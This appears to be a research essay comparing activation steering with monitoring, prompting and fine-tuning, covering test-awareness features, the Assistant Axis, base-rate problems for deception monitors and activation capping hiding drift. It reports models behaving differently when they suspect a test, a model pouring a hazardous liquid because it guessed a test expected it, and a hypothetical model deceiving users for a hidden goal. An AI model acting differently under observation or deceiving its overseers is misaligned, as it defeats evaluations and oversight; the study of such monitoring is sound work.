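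Finding no change is also ambiguous. Test awareness may make no difference, or the vector may have stopped the model from mentioning a test but not from taking it into account. Awareness can also improve some answers and worsen others, so suppressing it could leave the average almost unchanged. In an episode from *SayDo*, for example, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test, guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid, and poured it despite the hazard.

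Developers can avoid some of these difficulties with more realistic tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulated ordinary use of GPT-5.2 and found that three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Traditional tests were much further off. But the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that some risks arise only in tasks so consequential that a model could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the setting. Steering may still be worth trying for those risks, provided that researchers report the results with their controls and treat them as one piece of evidence.

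### Monitoring runs in the other direction

When we steer a model, we set a cause to get a particular effect. A good cause for control leaves little uncertainty about the effect, so H(E|Ĉ) is small, where the hat means that we set C. When we monitor a model, we infer the state S from a reading R, which has no hat because we observe it rather than set it. We want R to leave little uncertainty about S, which means a small H(S|R).

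A variable that is excellent for control can be nearly useless for monitoring, and vice versa. Pulling a train's emergency brake reliably stops the train, but people pull it so rarely that its position doesn't help explain why trains are sometimes late. A barometer is useful for monitoring the weather but not for controlling it. Language models provide examples of both kinds. The linear probes in AxBench, for instance, detected concepts well but steered poorly.

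In Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of the features for test awareness worked better for control than for monitoring. Suppressing them changed the model's behaviour. To test whether they also predicted behaviour without steering, the researchers sampled ten replies from the earlier version of the model for each of the 100 tempting situations. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance.

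The Assistant Axis shows the same contrast. Lu and colleagues recorded the model's position on the axis in 2,750 opening exchanges and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. One reason is that different characters, such as an angel and a demon, can be about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

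A position near the assistant end is fairly good evidence that the model is behaving normally, because such positions very rarely led to harmful replies. A position far from that end is much weaker evidence of danger, since it may largely reflect the subject of the conversation. The user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position.

Rare states make monitoring harder still. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 99% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Then only about 9% of its alarms are correct:

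0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

False alarms may be acceptable if a person can check each one with little effort, but not if an alarm shuts down the service. For control, the corresponding error is steering an honest reply, which may matter much less. If doing so is harmless, an operator can steer every reply without knowing which ones are deceptive.

Using the same direction for monitoring and capping can also hide drift. Activation capping keeps the model's position on the axis at or above τ, so a monitor that reads the position after the cap can't detect how far the model would otherwise have drifted. The operator has to take the reading before the cap.

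### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer can often pursue the same goal by changing the prompt or the model's weights. Prompting beat both fine-tuning and steering in AxBench, and it had smaller side effects than LoRA and two steering methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. If a developer controls the prompt and wants to change how a model writes, these results give little reason to start with steering.

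Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's safety even when nobody intends it to. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model carried out 8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on sycophancy data and 61% after fine-tuning on hallucination data. Steering during training reduced the second figure considerably, so combining steering with fine-tuning may be more selective than fine-tuning alone.

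Prompting has a less clear advantage in stability. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues, which found that a model drifts from the character in its system prompt within a few turns because it attends less to the prompt as the conversation goes on. Activation capping doesn't fade this way because it applies at every token. Users can also write their own prompts, but they normally can't remove a vector or change the weights. A vector may still fail, though, on prompts that users can find. None of these studies compares all three methods under attack, although that comparison matters most for suppressing a dangerous behaviour.

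### Should one dimension come first?

One reason to put stability first is that we measure range and selectivity in particular circumstances, and the measurements are of little use if they don't carry over to the circumstances of use. Goyal and Daumé's vectors, for example, appeared selective until the two tested them with jailbreaks.

One argument for selectivity is that a steering vector that weakens another safeguard leaves us worse off than if we had done nothing, whereas one that has no effect on some prompts leaves us with the original model on those prompts. This is a good reason to be cautious about steering a model that already behaves acceptably. The argument is weaker if the vector sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect, or if a company released the model only because it was relying on the vector.

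The four tasks don't support a single ranking of the dimensions. Someone who tests a model by steering needs selectivity above all, because a vector that suppresses ethical behaviour along with test awareness in every scenario is perfectly stable but makes every test result wrong. Someone who suppresses instructions for weapons can accept a moderate loss of fluency, but not a vector that fails in some formats. For sycophancy, a vector that works in most conversations may be good enough if it has usable intermediate settings and doesn't affect safety.

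Different tasks need different properties, but every task needs those properties to be stable, because we can rely on a property only where it holds. A company that suppresses one danger needs its other safeguards to survive under attack, and a monitor has to identify the right state in unfamiliar conversations.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that an intervention for safety must be "robust, specific, and mechanistically understood", which is more than any of these views requires. The first two requirements correspond roughly to stability and selectivity. They add the third because steering might otherwise suppress the visible symptoms without changing the computation that produces them.

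Whether we need to know how an intervention works also depends on the task. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and a vector that reliably stops a model from giving instructions for making nerve agents would be valuable even if nobody could explain it. But reliability is hard to establish when the failures that matter are too rare to find by testing, and knowing the mechanism could help us predict them. If a model deceives its users in pursuit of some goal, suppressing the deception would be worse than inadequate, because the goal would remain and developers would lose the behaviour that could have alerted them to it.
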